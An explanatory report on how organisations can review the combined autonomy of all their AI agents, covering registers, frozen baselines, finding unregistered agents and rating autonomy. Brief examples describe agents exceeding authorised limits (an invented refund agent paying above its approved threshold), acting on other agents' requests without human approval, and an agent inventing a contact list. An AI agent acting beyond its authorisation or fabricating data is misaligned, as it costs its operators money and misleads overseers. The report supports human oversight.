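# Quarterly reviews of the combined autonomy of an organisation's AI agents

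## Why approving agents one at a time is not enough

A quarterly review of combined autonomy examines what all of an organisation's AI agents together are allowed to do, and actually do, without a person approving it first. Organisations usually approve agents one at a time. A department proposes an agent or a change to one, somebody assesses the risk, and the agent goes live with conditions attached. This procedure can work properly every time and still leave the organisation with a level of combined autonomy that nobody would have accepted in a single proposal. The review therefore covers the whole agent portfolio, meaning every agent that the organisation runs or lets act on its behalf, including agents inside software it has bought.

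### What an agent is, and four senses of autonomy

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that works towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer does not qualify. The model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions. That software can hold an action back until a person approves it.

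Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates this from the agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. A programming agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. A portfolio review has to cover both, because it is concerned with consequential actions that happen before anyone has agreed to them. An action is consequential if it changes data, money, access, equipment or someone's position outside the agent's own workspace.

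What an agent can do is also separate from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from ExxonMobil based on a comparison with human staff. An employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need a signature first. An agent's capability likewise sets an upper bound, and the organisation chooses how much of it to permit.

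A review needs to divide permission into finer categories, because what the organisation approved, what the settings allow and what the agent does can come to differ. The categories in the table were devised for this purpose, and the retailer whose agent answers complaints and refunds customers is invented.

| Term | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent is technically able to do, whatever its permissions | Judge a complaint and pay out any sum through the payment service |
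| Authorised autonomy | What the organisation has formally permitted without prior human approval | Refunds up to €50 |
| Configured autonomy | What current permissions, tools and approval settings allow, whether or not anyone authorised it | Refunds up to €200, because an engineer raised the limit in the December rush and never lowered it |
| Exercised autonomy | What the agent's records show it doing without prior human approval | 4,100 refunds last quarter, 230 of them above €50, the largest €140 |

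Someone who reads only the approval form sees €50. The €200 setting and the 230 payments are both unauthorised expansions, meaning that they exceed the approved level without the required approval. The unused authority between €140 and €200 also matters, because the agent could use it tomorrow, or someone could trick it into doing so with a false complaint.

An agent's exercised autonomy can also rise when nobody changes its permissions. David Baum, who runs a company that sells agent-governance software, gives an example in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*. After a model change, confidence rises just enough to pass a threshold that the old model did not reach, and a decision goes through unaudited. If the refund agent hands complaints it is unsure about to a person, a more confident model will hand over fewer of them.

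### How an organisation approves one change

Suppose the head of customer service wants to raise the authorised limit from €50 to €80. She files a request that states the purpose, the tools and data involved, and the new limit. Published accounts from companies show reasonably well how such a request is then handled.

ExxonMobil has run an intake process for AI projects for two years, with risk questionnaires, trained risk advisors and a dashboard that tracks the projects. Zheng and colleagues report that the process worked well for conventional machine learning and generative applications but needs updating for agents. In their procedure, reviewers first establish what the agent can do. They then choose what level of autonomy to allow, weighing the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest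 level of autonomy, the system goes back for redesign.

In a case study that IMDA published, PwC Singapore splits responsibility for an application that drafts reports among three parties. A use case owner confirms the business need and stays accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, and the team that built the application manages model changes and updates. Dayos, an automation company in the same collection of case studies, scored each type of IT ticket before it let an agent handle requests. It considered how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

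*Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated* (Glassman, 2026) recommends a written mandate for each agent. The mandate lists the decisions the agent can take by itself, the money it can commit, the promises it can make and the cases it must pass to a member of staff. Glassman's example is close to the retailer's: a service agent that grants goodwill credits up to a fixed amount and hands over anything involving a safety issue or a legal claim. The retailer would add the approver's name, the date and any conditions. That dated, versioned record becomes the approved baseline for comparing later states of the agent.

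Later changes need the same care. IMDA added advice on them in May 2026, reasoning that small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. According to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*, the advice includes a formal procedure for reviewing changes, sorting updates by risk, and assessing downstream effects before deployment.

### How sound approvals add up to an unacceptable whole

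None of the problems below requires a careless approver.

The simplest problem is accumulation. Approvers set limits for each agent separately, but the costs of the agents' actions add up. For example, a customer of the invented retailer receives a broken lamp that cost €45. The refund agent returns the €45, a loyalty agent sends a €20 credit as an apology, and a delivery agent ships a second lamp. Each agent stays within its mandate, but together they give away €110 in value over a €45 lamp. Daily ceilings add up in the same way. If the finance director must sign for any agent that can commit more than €10,000 a day, twelve agents with ceilings of €8,000 can together commit €96,000 a day without her signature.

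Tiered approval can make this harder to see. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sends agents with little autonomy through a lightweight process and escalates more autonomous ones for further review. Tiering is sensible because it focuses reviewers' time where a single failure would do the most harm. But under any such scheme, agents with little autonomy can accumulate without senior people noticing, unless someone also counts them.

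Counting an organisation's agents can be difficult. Baum describes developers who build an agent as a side project and change jobs without turning it off, departments that independently connect agents to outside tools, and suppliers that embed agents in subscription software, many of them switched on by default. He says that when a board member asks how many agents the company has, the answer is often "I don't know". Baum has an interest in saying so, but IMDA also lists uncontrolled proliferation, which it calls agent sprawl, among the risks of running many agents.

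Interactions between agents create risks that do not appear in any single agent's application. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, explains that business units automate their work separately, but their agents then have to coordinate. For example, a personnel agent processing a new hire needs the IT agent to provide access and the finance agent to set up pay. IMDA gives an example that fits the retailer. A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both purposes are reasonable, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. An agent may also act on another agent's request without any person having approved it.

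Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, because some failures arise only when agents interact, and testing each agent alone will miss them. It is less clear how often such failures happen in companies today. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Organisations had several agents, which interacted mostly through shared documents, calendars and code.

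Even such indirect contact can cause trouble. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a 93-person contact list, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list because the file seemed to prove that it existed. The damage was lost time, but in a company the empty file might be a supplier record.

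The third difficulty is that several agents may depend on the same supervisor. Many approvals are sound only because a person supervises the agent, for example by approving large refunds or reading the exceptions. Each application is written as if that person has time. Suppose the refund agent passes 30 cases a day to a team leader, who spends four minutes on each. That takes two hours, which is manageable. If four more agents are approved over the year with the same condition and the same load, the team leader will have ten hours of checking to do each day.

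According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers then trust outputs they no longer examine and approve them by reflex, possibly long before any failure comes to light. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed control architecture for companies' agents, similarly argues that a board's approval of a deployment is no evidence that its members can cope with the variety of behaviour the system will produce. This may be the least visible of the problems, because the fifth approval weakens the human review on which the first four relied, and nobody reopens those four.

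Assessing downstream effects as part of each approval helps with interactions between agents that the assessor knows about. It helps less with accumulation, because each request adds only a little to what already exists and so looks harmless. It cannot catch changes that nobody requests, such as the forgotten €200 limit or an agent that a supplier switches on in an update. To catch those, someone has to review the agents' combined autonomy on a fixed date, whether or not a request is waiting.

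### The review as a cycle

The review runs through five steps, and the last one supplies the starting point for the next quarter.

1. List the agents. The agent register holds each agent's owner, purpose, tools, data access and authorised autonomy.
2. Rate them. Reviewers place every agent on a common scale of autonomy, so that a refund agent and a programming agent become comparable.
3. Combine the ratings. The result is a portfolio profile, a set of measures that describes the autonomy of all the agents at one date. It has to take in the links between agents and the load on supervisors, since a list of separate ratings would miss both.
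4. Check the ratings against evidence. Reviewers compare the approvals with the actual settings and the agents' records. The retailer's 230 excess refunds would come to light here.
5. Decide. The organisation confirms, lowers or withdraws autonomy, retires agents or holds back new approvals, and updates the register and the baselines accordingly.

Agent owners supply the facts and explain what has changed. The security team reads permissions and logs, and the risk function rates the agents and assembles the profile. A committee of the board sets the limits on combined autonomy and decides matters beyond management's authority. Internal audit tests whether the others did their work properly. Each organisation will divide the work differently, but those who grant autonomy should not be the only ones to review it. A head of service who asked for a higher refund limit to shorten the queue has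 a reason to judge that limit harmless, and an approver who rechecks her own approval is likely to repeat the reasoning that led to it. Both also see mainly the agents they have dealt with themselves.

Banks call the remedy "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, describes this as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. It also says that the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than on organisational structure. Independence alone is not enough, because a reviewer from another department who cannot read an agent's logs will find little. The agents' owners and approvers should therefore take part in the review.

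### What the review borrows

A quarterly review can borrow from three existing practices. In access control, periodic recertification requires a manager to confirm at set intervals that each account holder still needs their access, or remove it. *Agentic AI Governance Best Practices*, from the security vendor Akamai, already includes the completion rate of agent recertification among its metrics. Banks assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Management Solutions, a consultancy, traces this idea to the 2011 version of the model risk guidance, although the current version does not cover agentic AI. Internal auditors test whether a control works as its owner claims.

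The nearest published practice is Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP04 Implement organizational agent portfolio management and governance at scale*, which recommends quarterly reviews of an organisation's agents, using a central catalogue of their owners and dependencies. These reviews assess use, cost efficiency, redundancy and technical health, but not autonomy. The refund agent could therefore do well on all four measures while its settings let it pay out four times its authorised limit.

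As of October 2026, no published standard appears to cover the whole cycle. The register, recertification, aggregate assessment and audit have precedents in established practice, and recent frameworks such as ExxonMobil's provide scales for rating an agent's autonomy. This report puts these parts together into one quarterly review of combined autonomy, centred on a portfolio profile.

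## Building the register and the approved baseline

### What counts as one agent

An organisation has to decide what counts as one agent before it can fill in the agent register. Microsoft alone uses at least two definitions. In its security product, Defender, an agent is a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so a programmer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 15 project folders on one laptop adds one entry. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, starts from a specification called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company has one blueprint for a "Sales Assistant Agent", and its sales teams deploy five agents from it, each for a different region or type of customer.

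The choice changes the total even in a small portfolio. Suppose the retailer has written a stock agent that runs as six copies, one per warehouse, each with its own account and settings. Its refund, loyalty and delivery agents run as one copy each and pass complaints to one another. It has also bought a helpdesk program with four agent features.

| Unit of count | What the retailer counts | Total |
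|---|---|---|
| Composed system | The three complaint agents as one, the stock agent as another | 2 |
| Specification | Stock, refund, loyalty, delivery | 4 |
| Running instance | Six stock agents and three complaint agents | 9 |
| Running instance or bought feature | The nine above and the four helpdesk features | 13 |

The last row can grow quickly. Baum told TechTarget that a single subscription application might contain three, five or ten AI features, each acting as an independent agent with its own data access.

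The most useful unit for a review of autonomy is the running instance with its own account, permissions or settings, because limits can change at that level. If an engineer raises the order limit for one warehouse, a register with a single entry for the stock agent has no place to record the change. Extra copies that the software starts during a busy hour share the same settings, so they don't need separate entries. A purchased feature needs an entry if it can take consequential actions.

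Each entry should also name the agent's specification and any composed system it belongs to. The specification matters because, as Microsoft documents, permissions granted to a blueprint pass to every agent identity made from it, so one edit can widen the access of all five sales agents.

Personal agents are harder to place in the register. In *Building AI Governance for the Agentic Enterprise*, a blog post from the governance vendor Credo AI, SchianodiCola and Sokoloff (2026) expect many of them to become as ordinary as spreadsheets and argue that tightly contained ones with immaterial risk may not need registering. That is reasonable for a review of individual risks, but it would leave small agents that accumulate unnoticed out of the combined total. A compromise is to give each type of personal agent one group entry that records the number of users and the shared settings.

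Published totals are hard to interpret without a stated unit. Slides by Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026), in *How Microsoft Does IT*, give "500k+" as the combined total of Microsoft's enabled apps and agents. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* reports more than 500,000 agents and doesn't mention apps. Any total given to a board should include its unit.

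### What an entry contains

Published templates add to the basic fields of owner, purpose, tools, data access and authorised autonomy. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Enterprise Agentic AI Governance Playbook*, a consultancy's guide, adds a risk tier, the environment the agent runs in and the date of its last review. SchianodiCola and Sokoloff would record whether the agent can write or modify data, since cancelling an order is a very different power from reading one. The register also needs a field for the agent's autonomy level.

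Software can fill in part of the register. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that the registry in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, automatically collects each agent's owner, the platform that created it, where its makers published it, its lifecycle state and its intended users. Microsoft's IT staff then check the inventory and resolve discrepancies with the product teams. The registry also helps them find duplicate, unused and ownerless agents. None of the five fields shows what an agent may do without asking, so that information has to come from the approval.

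An organisation needs a rule for what happens to an agent when its owner leaves. Powers and colleagues report that Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, one of them a full-time employee, and that an agent without an owner faces deletion. The company does not enforce ownership for its simplest agents, which have no files or actions, because somebody else can take them over at little risk. Its minimum standard for inventories also requires a record of who made each change, when, where and what it altered.

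### Freezing the approved baseline

The approved baseline has to stay fixed while the register changes with the agents. Software companies already keep a comparable record, the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that such lists omit the most consequential fact about an agent, what it is allowed to do, and proposes an additional record of the agent's authority that reviewers can follow across changes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a wider "agent bill of materials" that covers the model, the instructions, the tool servers and the permissions. The survey presents this as a conceptual specification, so its fields and format are not settled practice.

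The table combines these proposals with the approval settings, spending limits and expiry date needed for a review of autonomy. The values shown for the refund agent are invented.

| Field | What the baseline records | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, with proof of identity where available | Version 4.2, automatic updates off |
| Instructions | Full text, including any memory loaded at the start | Version 7 |
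| Tools | Every tool and tool server, with its description | Order database, payment service, email |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, write or run | Read orders, issue refunds, send email |
| Approval settings | Actions that must wait for a person | Refunds above €50, any complaint that mentions an injury |
| Spending limits | Ceilings per action and per day | €50 per refund, €3,000 a day |
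| Expiry date | When the authorisation lapses unless someone renews it | 31 December 2026 |

The model is the hardest item to freeze. If the organisation holds the model's files, it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the organisation has no files to check. The survey proposes that the supplier issue a certificate tying the model's name to a versioned service. If the supplier doesn't offer one, the organisation can store the version name, a fixed set of test complaints and the agent's answers to them. Rerunning the complaints later gives some indication of whether the model has changed, although an agent's answers also vary by chance.

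Tool servers pose a similar problem. The survey warns that a server can insert new instructions while the agent is working, so a baseline that records only the server's name does not establish what the agent will receive from it. Bought features are the least transparent. Their baseline can record the product version, the administrator's settings and the supplier's description. If the supplier keeps the model and instructions secret, those entries can be marked "not disclosed".

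The values must come from the approval, not from the running system. Suppose the retailer creates its first baselines by exporting every agent's current settings. The refund agent's forgotten €200 limit would then become its approved limit, and every later comparison would find nothing wrong. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the authorised values from the approval document.
2. Export the current settings and list every difference.
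3. Correct each difference, or have someone with the authority approve it.
4. Store the result as a read-only file with a version number, date and approver's name.

If an old agent has no approval document, the baseline should show "none on record" until somebody decides. Each approved change creates a new version and leaves the old one in place, so a reviewer in October can still see what the organisation had authorised in June.

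### Finding agents that nobody registered

A register built from approval requests misses any agent that nobody submitted. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), paid for by the vendor Token Security, respondents most often named internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms (47%) as locations of unregistered agents. 40% named each of two others, subscription software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers. No single record covers all of these places, so the search needs several sources.

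**Identity systems** list accounts and their permissions. They work well when every agent has its own account. An agent that borrows an employee's login looks like that employee, and several agents sharing a service account look like a single agent. Baum adds that identity systems do not show when software is using a person's permissions 200 times an hour.

**Gateway logs** record traffic from the company network to outside services, including those that supply language models. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the limits of these logs. They show a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look identical if both call the same model supplier. Laptops outside the office network may bypass the gateway, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Discovery tools also depend on catalogues.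 Microsoft's tool has more than 31,000 applications in its catalogue and cannot discover any others.

**Suppliers' consoles** are the administration pages of the products in which people build or run agents. They provide details that network logs lack, but each shows only some of the organisation's agents. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes four places to look within Microsoft 365 alone. One console counts published agents and another includes drafts, so their totals differ even though each is correct within its own scope. Microsoft is merging its registries into Agent 365, and Microsoft (2026) announced a public preview in May that brings in agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms. Even a merged console covers only the products it supports, so it can miss a home-made script.

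Cloud bills and code repositories can fill some of these gaps. The points below are inferred from how such records arise, not from tests. A bill shows which department pays for model use, and an unexplained charge is a good reason to ask questions. But a bill may combine ten agents into one line, and it omits agents on free accounts or flat-fee subscriptions. A search of repositories can find programs that call a model and run tools, including ones that use hardly any paid service. It will also find experiments that nobody switched on, and it will miss agents that staff built without writing code.

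Home-made scripts may escape all five sources. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that scans Windows laptops, and tested it five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a set of other programs. Two simple rules based only on behaviour, such as holding an internet connection while running commands, also flagged every harmless script that behaved the same way. The detector, which also checks what service a program is connected to, flagged none of those scripts and found every agent in most runs. An intermittently running agent appeared in only about one scan in three.

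Canale and Soulis consider their test too small to rank detectors, but the last result suggests that a single scan on the last day of the quarter would miss about two-thirds of such agents. Ten scans would miss about 2% if each had an independent one-in-three chance of catching a given agent.

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a sensible way to handle newly found agents. Software checks the sources of activity records against the register. If a source is not registered, the software opens an entry marked "pending review" and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier. It also stores a record of every search, including those that found nothing. The retailer could do the same however it finds an agent, provided that it does not count pending agents as approved.

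### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Even a thorough search will miss some agents, and the register cannot show how many. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number missing from the overlap between two lists. Using it for AI agents is this report's proposal, not reported practice.

Suppose the retailer's identity system reveals 160 agents and its gateway logs reveal 120. Staff match the lists and find 96 agents on both. Of the 120 agents in the gateway logs, then, 96 are also in the identity system, which is 80%. If the gateway's agents are a fair sample of all agents, the identity system covers about 80% of the whole portfolio. Its 160 agents are 80% of 200, or in one step:

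160 × 120 / 96 = 200

The two lists together contain 160 + 120 − 96 = 184 different agents, which leaves about 16 on neither list. This estimate is uncertain because chance affects the overlap. The usual 95% interval runs from about 189 to 211 agents in total, or between 5 and 27 on neither list.

The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an agent in the identity system is no more likely than any other agent to appear in the gateway logs. This is often untrue, because agents that the IT department set up properly tend to appear in both sources, and improvised ones in neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the sources were independent, and because the method divides by the overlap, its estimate of the portfolio's size is too low.

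Suppose the retailer has 260 agents. Two hundred run on company platforms, where the two sources are independent. One source finds 160 of them, the other finds 120, and 96 appear in both. The other 60 agents are scripts on laptops that use employees' logins and local models, so neither source can find them. The calculation still gives a total of 200. The retailer would report 16 unseen agents when the true number is 76, and the 95% interval would not account for the missing scripts.

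The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one source mainly finds cloud agents and the other mainly finds agents on laptops, because the overlap will be small. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff fail to recognise 16 of the 96 shared agents because their names differ, the overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 240. Both lists should therefore use the same unit of count and cover the same period, and someone should check the unmatched entries by hand.

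When both sources are more likely to include well-managed agents, the retailer should treat 200 as a minimum. It could report "184 agents found, probably at least 16 more", and list the places that neither source covers.

### What surveys and forecasts report about inventories

Most published figures on agent inventories come from companies that sell tools for managing agents. SAP LeanIX (2026) surveyed 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers online in March 2026, all from its own customers and 70% from companies in Europe. Forty-nine per cent reported at least partial visibility into the agents in use or the AI features available in existing applications. SAP, which owns LeanIX, summarises this as fewer than half of organisations being able to see an inventory of their agents, and that claim is widely repeated. However, the survey did not ask whether respondents had a complete register,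 and the share who do is probably lower than 49%.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token Security collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, also helped write the questionnaire. In the survey, 82% reported discovering previously unknown agents during the past year, which the headline presents as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents. Organisations that search harder will discover more. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of the respondents must belong to both groups, so confidence is weak evidence of a complete register.

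In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Strata, 21% of organisations said they maintained a register in real time and 32% said they kept records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The survey did not check whether the registers were complete.

Forecasts of agent numbers deserve even more caution. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that an average global Fortune 500 enterprise will use over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Its press release neither defines an agent nor explains the method. The 2025 figure is puzzling because fewer than 15 agents at each of 500 companies would total fewer than 7,500, yet Microsoft alone reported more than 100,000 when it announced Agent 365 in late 2025. Either Gartner counts something much narrower, or by "average"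 it means a typical enterprise rather than an arithmetic mean. A company can use the forecast to support planning for rapid growth, but not to work out how many entries its register should have.

Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. If that forecast held for a company with 300 purchased applications, it would have 120 products to check, in addition to any agents it built itself.

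## Rating the autonomy of a single agent

Every agent in the register needs an autonomy level. Several published scales provide levels, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank at the top of one and in the middle of another. Reviewers can also use different evidence, rating authorised autonomy from the approval document, configured autonomy from code and settings, and exercised autonomy from records of what the agent did.

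### Three scales

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rate an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

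At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the work and can take over the rest at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who can comment on the plan and the findings but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle, such as a tool that requires a password, or when it needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with access to the activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and the agent delivers the finished report.

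This scale leaves out how much damage an agent could do. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision would rate high on it.

At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues use one scale for what an agent may do and another for what it can do.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": the agent does one local task when a person calls it | Recognises patterns or reasons simply when called |
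| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent decides within them | Runs, monitors and adapts an entire operation |

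An agent's capability rating limits its allowed level, so an agent rated C3 can be allowed A3 at most. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate between A1 and A3.

An A3 agent may act without explicit approval if someone can reverse the action or if measures are in place to limit the harm, which is a looser definition than the level's nickname suggests. Zheng and colleagues count a programming agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical process.

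Gartner (2026) recommends four levels based on access and approval. An "observe" agent reads defined data and shows the result only to the person who asked. An "advise" agent makes recommendations or drafts, and a person reviews every output and carries out any action. An agent that acts with approval can write data, send messages or change settings, but only after a person approves each action. An agent that acts autonomously works within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results. Gartner also recommends stricter controls at each higher level, from access limits and usage logs for the simplest agents to continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs for the most autonomous. Its press release reports no test of the scale.

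### One agent on all three scales

The table shows ratings of the authorised autonomy of the fictional retailer's refund agent, which may pay refunds of up to €50 without human approval unless the complaint mentions an injury.

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | Staff approve selected cases and otherwise stay out |
| Zheng and colleagues | C3, with A3 or A4 | The agent does a defined task, but reviewers may disagree about whether anyone supervises small refunds |
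| Gartner | Level 4 of 4 | The level below requires approval of every action |

The uncertainty over A3 and A4 comes from the rule on reversibility. A C3 agent has a ceiling of A3, which means that unapproved refunds must be reversible or come with measures that limit harm. The retailer can't easily get money back from a customer, so the rating depends on those measures. One reviewer may accept the agent's €3,000 daily limit as sufficient and rate the agent A3, while another may decide that the agent is working at A4, above its ceiling. If the second reviewer is right, the retailer should require approval for every refund or add a safeguard, such as a day's delay in which staff can cancel a payment.

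The scale by Feng and colleagues has a different problem, which is that they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, but an employee approves the refund, so the rating in the table applies only if reviewers treat the employee as the user. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent could be rated level 4 when a second agent is its approver and no person approves anything. A review of autonomy should count only approval by people.

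None of the scales measures the size of a limit. When an engineer raised the refund agent's limit from €50 to €200, the agent's level stayed the same on all three. Reviewers can reduce this problem by rating each type of action separately and recording its limit. On Gartner's scale, the refund agent is currently at level 4 for refunds up to €200 and level 3 for larger ones. The agent's overall level is then the highest of these.

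Gartner's boundary between levels 3 and 4 fits a portfolio review best, because it separates agents that always wait for approval from those that don't. But Gartner's top level includes both the refund agent and a system that runs a whole supply chain. An organisation that wants to separate them could use the ExxonMobil levels and mark every A3 agent that acts without prior approval.

### How ExxonMobil chooses an allowed level

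ExxonMobil's reviewers rate an agent's capability and weigh the risks. If they find the risks unacceptable, they consider allowing the agent a lower level of autonomy. At the lowest level, A1, a person starts each task and corrects any mistake directly.

Keeping the ratings separate lets the company raise or lower permission later without reassessing capability, as long as the agent stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. The same rule would suit an internal rating, which reviewers would check whenever there is a new version of the approved baseline.

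Zheng and colleagues apply the procedure to a system that advises engineers in oil and gas fields. The engineers have to review about 20,000 field reports a year, including job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. A supervising agent sends each question to a specialist agent, which might query a database, search operating procedures, read a drawing or calculate the right size for a piece of equipment.

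They rate the system C3 because it plans and uses tools to complete analyses that people define. It falls short of C4 because the supervising agent follows an established workflow instead of breaking an open-ended goal into its own plan. ExxonMobil could therefore let it work at A3, but holds it at A2, where it gives advice and people make every consequential decision. Zheng and colleagues give several reasons:

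- Nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent record of the truth.
- Many physical actions are irreversible. Engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.
- Correct interpretation often depends on engineers' judgement and unwritten knowledge.
- A mistake could endanger people or damage valuable equipment.

At A2, they argue, a mistake is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch. This is a good reason not to let the system act, but the first item on the list weakens it: if nobody can check a conclusion independently, an engineer may miss the flaw too. Gartner warns that advisory agents can anchor people's judgement, and the ExxonMobil scale itself lists worse human decisions as a risk at A2. Holding the system at A2 prevents it from acting on a bad conclusion, but engineers still need time and evidence to reject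 one.

Zheng and colleagues report only two deployments. The other, a data-engineering system rated C4, also operates one level below its ceiling. The paper gives no figures on errors or incidents and does not compare the procedure with another. The two cases show that the levels can describe real decisions, but they do not show that using the levels improves those decisions.

### Scoring code and settings

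*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rate agents from their code without running them. The method uses code because an approval document can't show what an engineer has configured since approval. The researchers developed it on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and applied it to ten AutoGen applications. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, then agreed on a final score.

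| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run code, and so take almost any action | 8 of 10 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to interactions | 3 of 10 |
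| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 |

Some of these scores depend on a single setting. AutoGen gives each agent a human-input setting with three values: always, only at the end, or never. A reviewer can read this setting in seconds, before the agent runs. A reviewer would also find the refund agent's €200 limit in its settings.

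A setting can still mislead a reviewer. AutoGen developers can build a system in which one agent talks to the user while others work in the background without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues found two applications arranged roughly this way. A reviewer who saw only that a person was involved would underrate the autonomy of the background agents.

Developers can also add tools from outside the framework, which makes the possible actions harder to identify. The three values for human input don't cover an approval threshold such as the retailer's, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it matters which actions need approval. The method also requires the code, which software suppliers may not share.

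Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it doesn't meet a success threshold, testers repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who offers advice, and so on. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

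This proposal, presented only as a sketch, would show how much help an agent needs. But the rating would depend on the agent's competence as well as its design. Two agents might both act without asking anyone, yet the less competent one could receive a lower autonomy rating because it fails more tasks. That agent may be the more worrying of the two for a portfolio review.

### Agreement between raters

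A rating is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for raters agreeing by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three researchers reached 0.64 overall, which the paper describes as substantial. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), followed by environment (0.60) and observability (0.47). They agreed least on actions (0.30), although what an agent can do is central to its risk.

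The researchers may have disagreed about actions less than the low kappa of 0.30 suggests. Eight applications received the higher rating for actions and two the middle one. If each researcher's ratings were split the same way, two researchers would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for human involvement gives a slightly higher figure, about 84%. With only ten applications, either figure could easily change in a larger test.

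There is less evidence for the scales based on levels. Zheng and colleagues want criteria that lead different reviewers to the same conclusion, but leave the study of how reviewers' judgements vary to future work. An organisation could run its own test by having two reviewers independently rate the same 30 agents, calculate kappa and discuss every disagreement. If they keep disagreeing about whether a spending ceiling makes an agent A3, the organisation needs a written rule.

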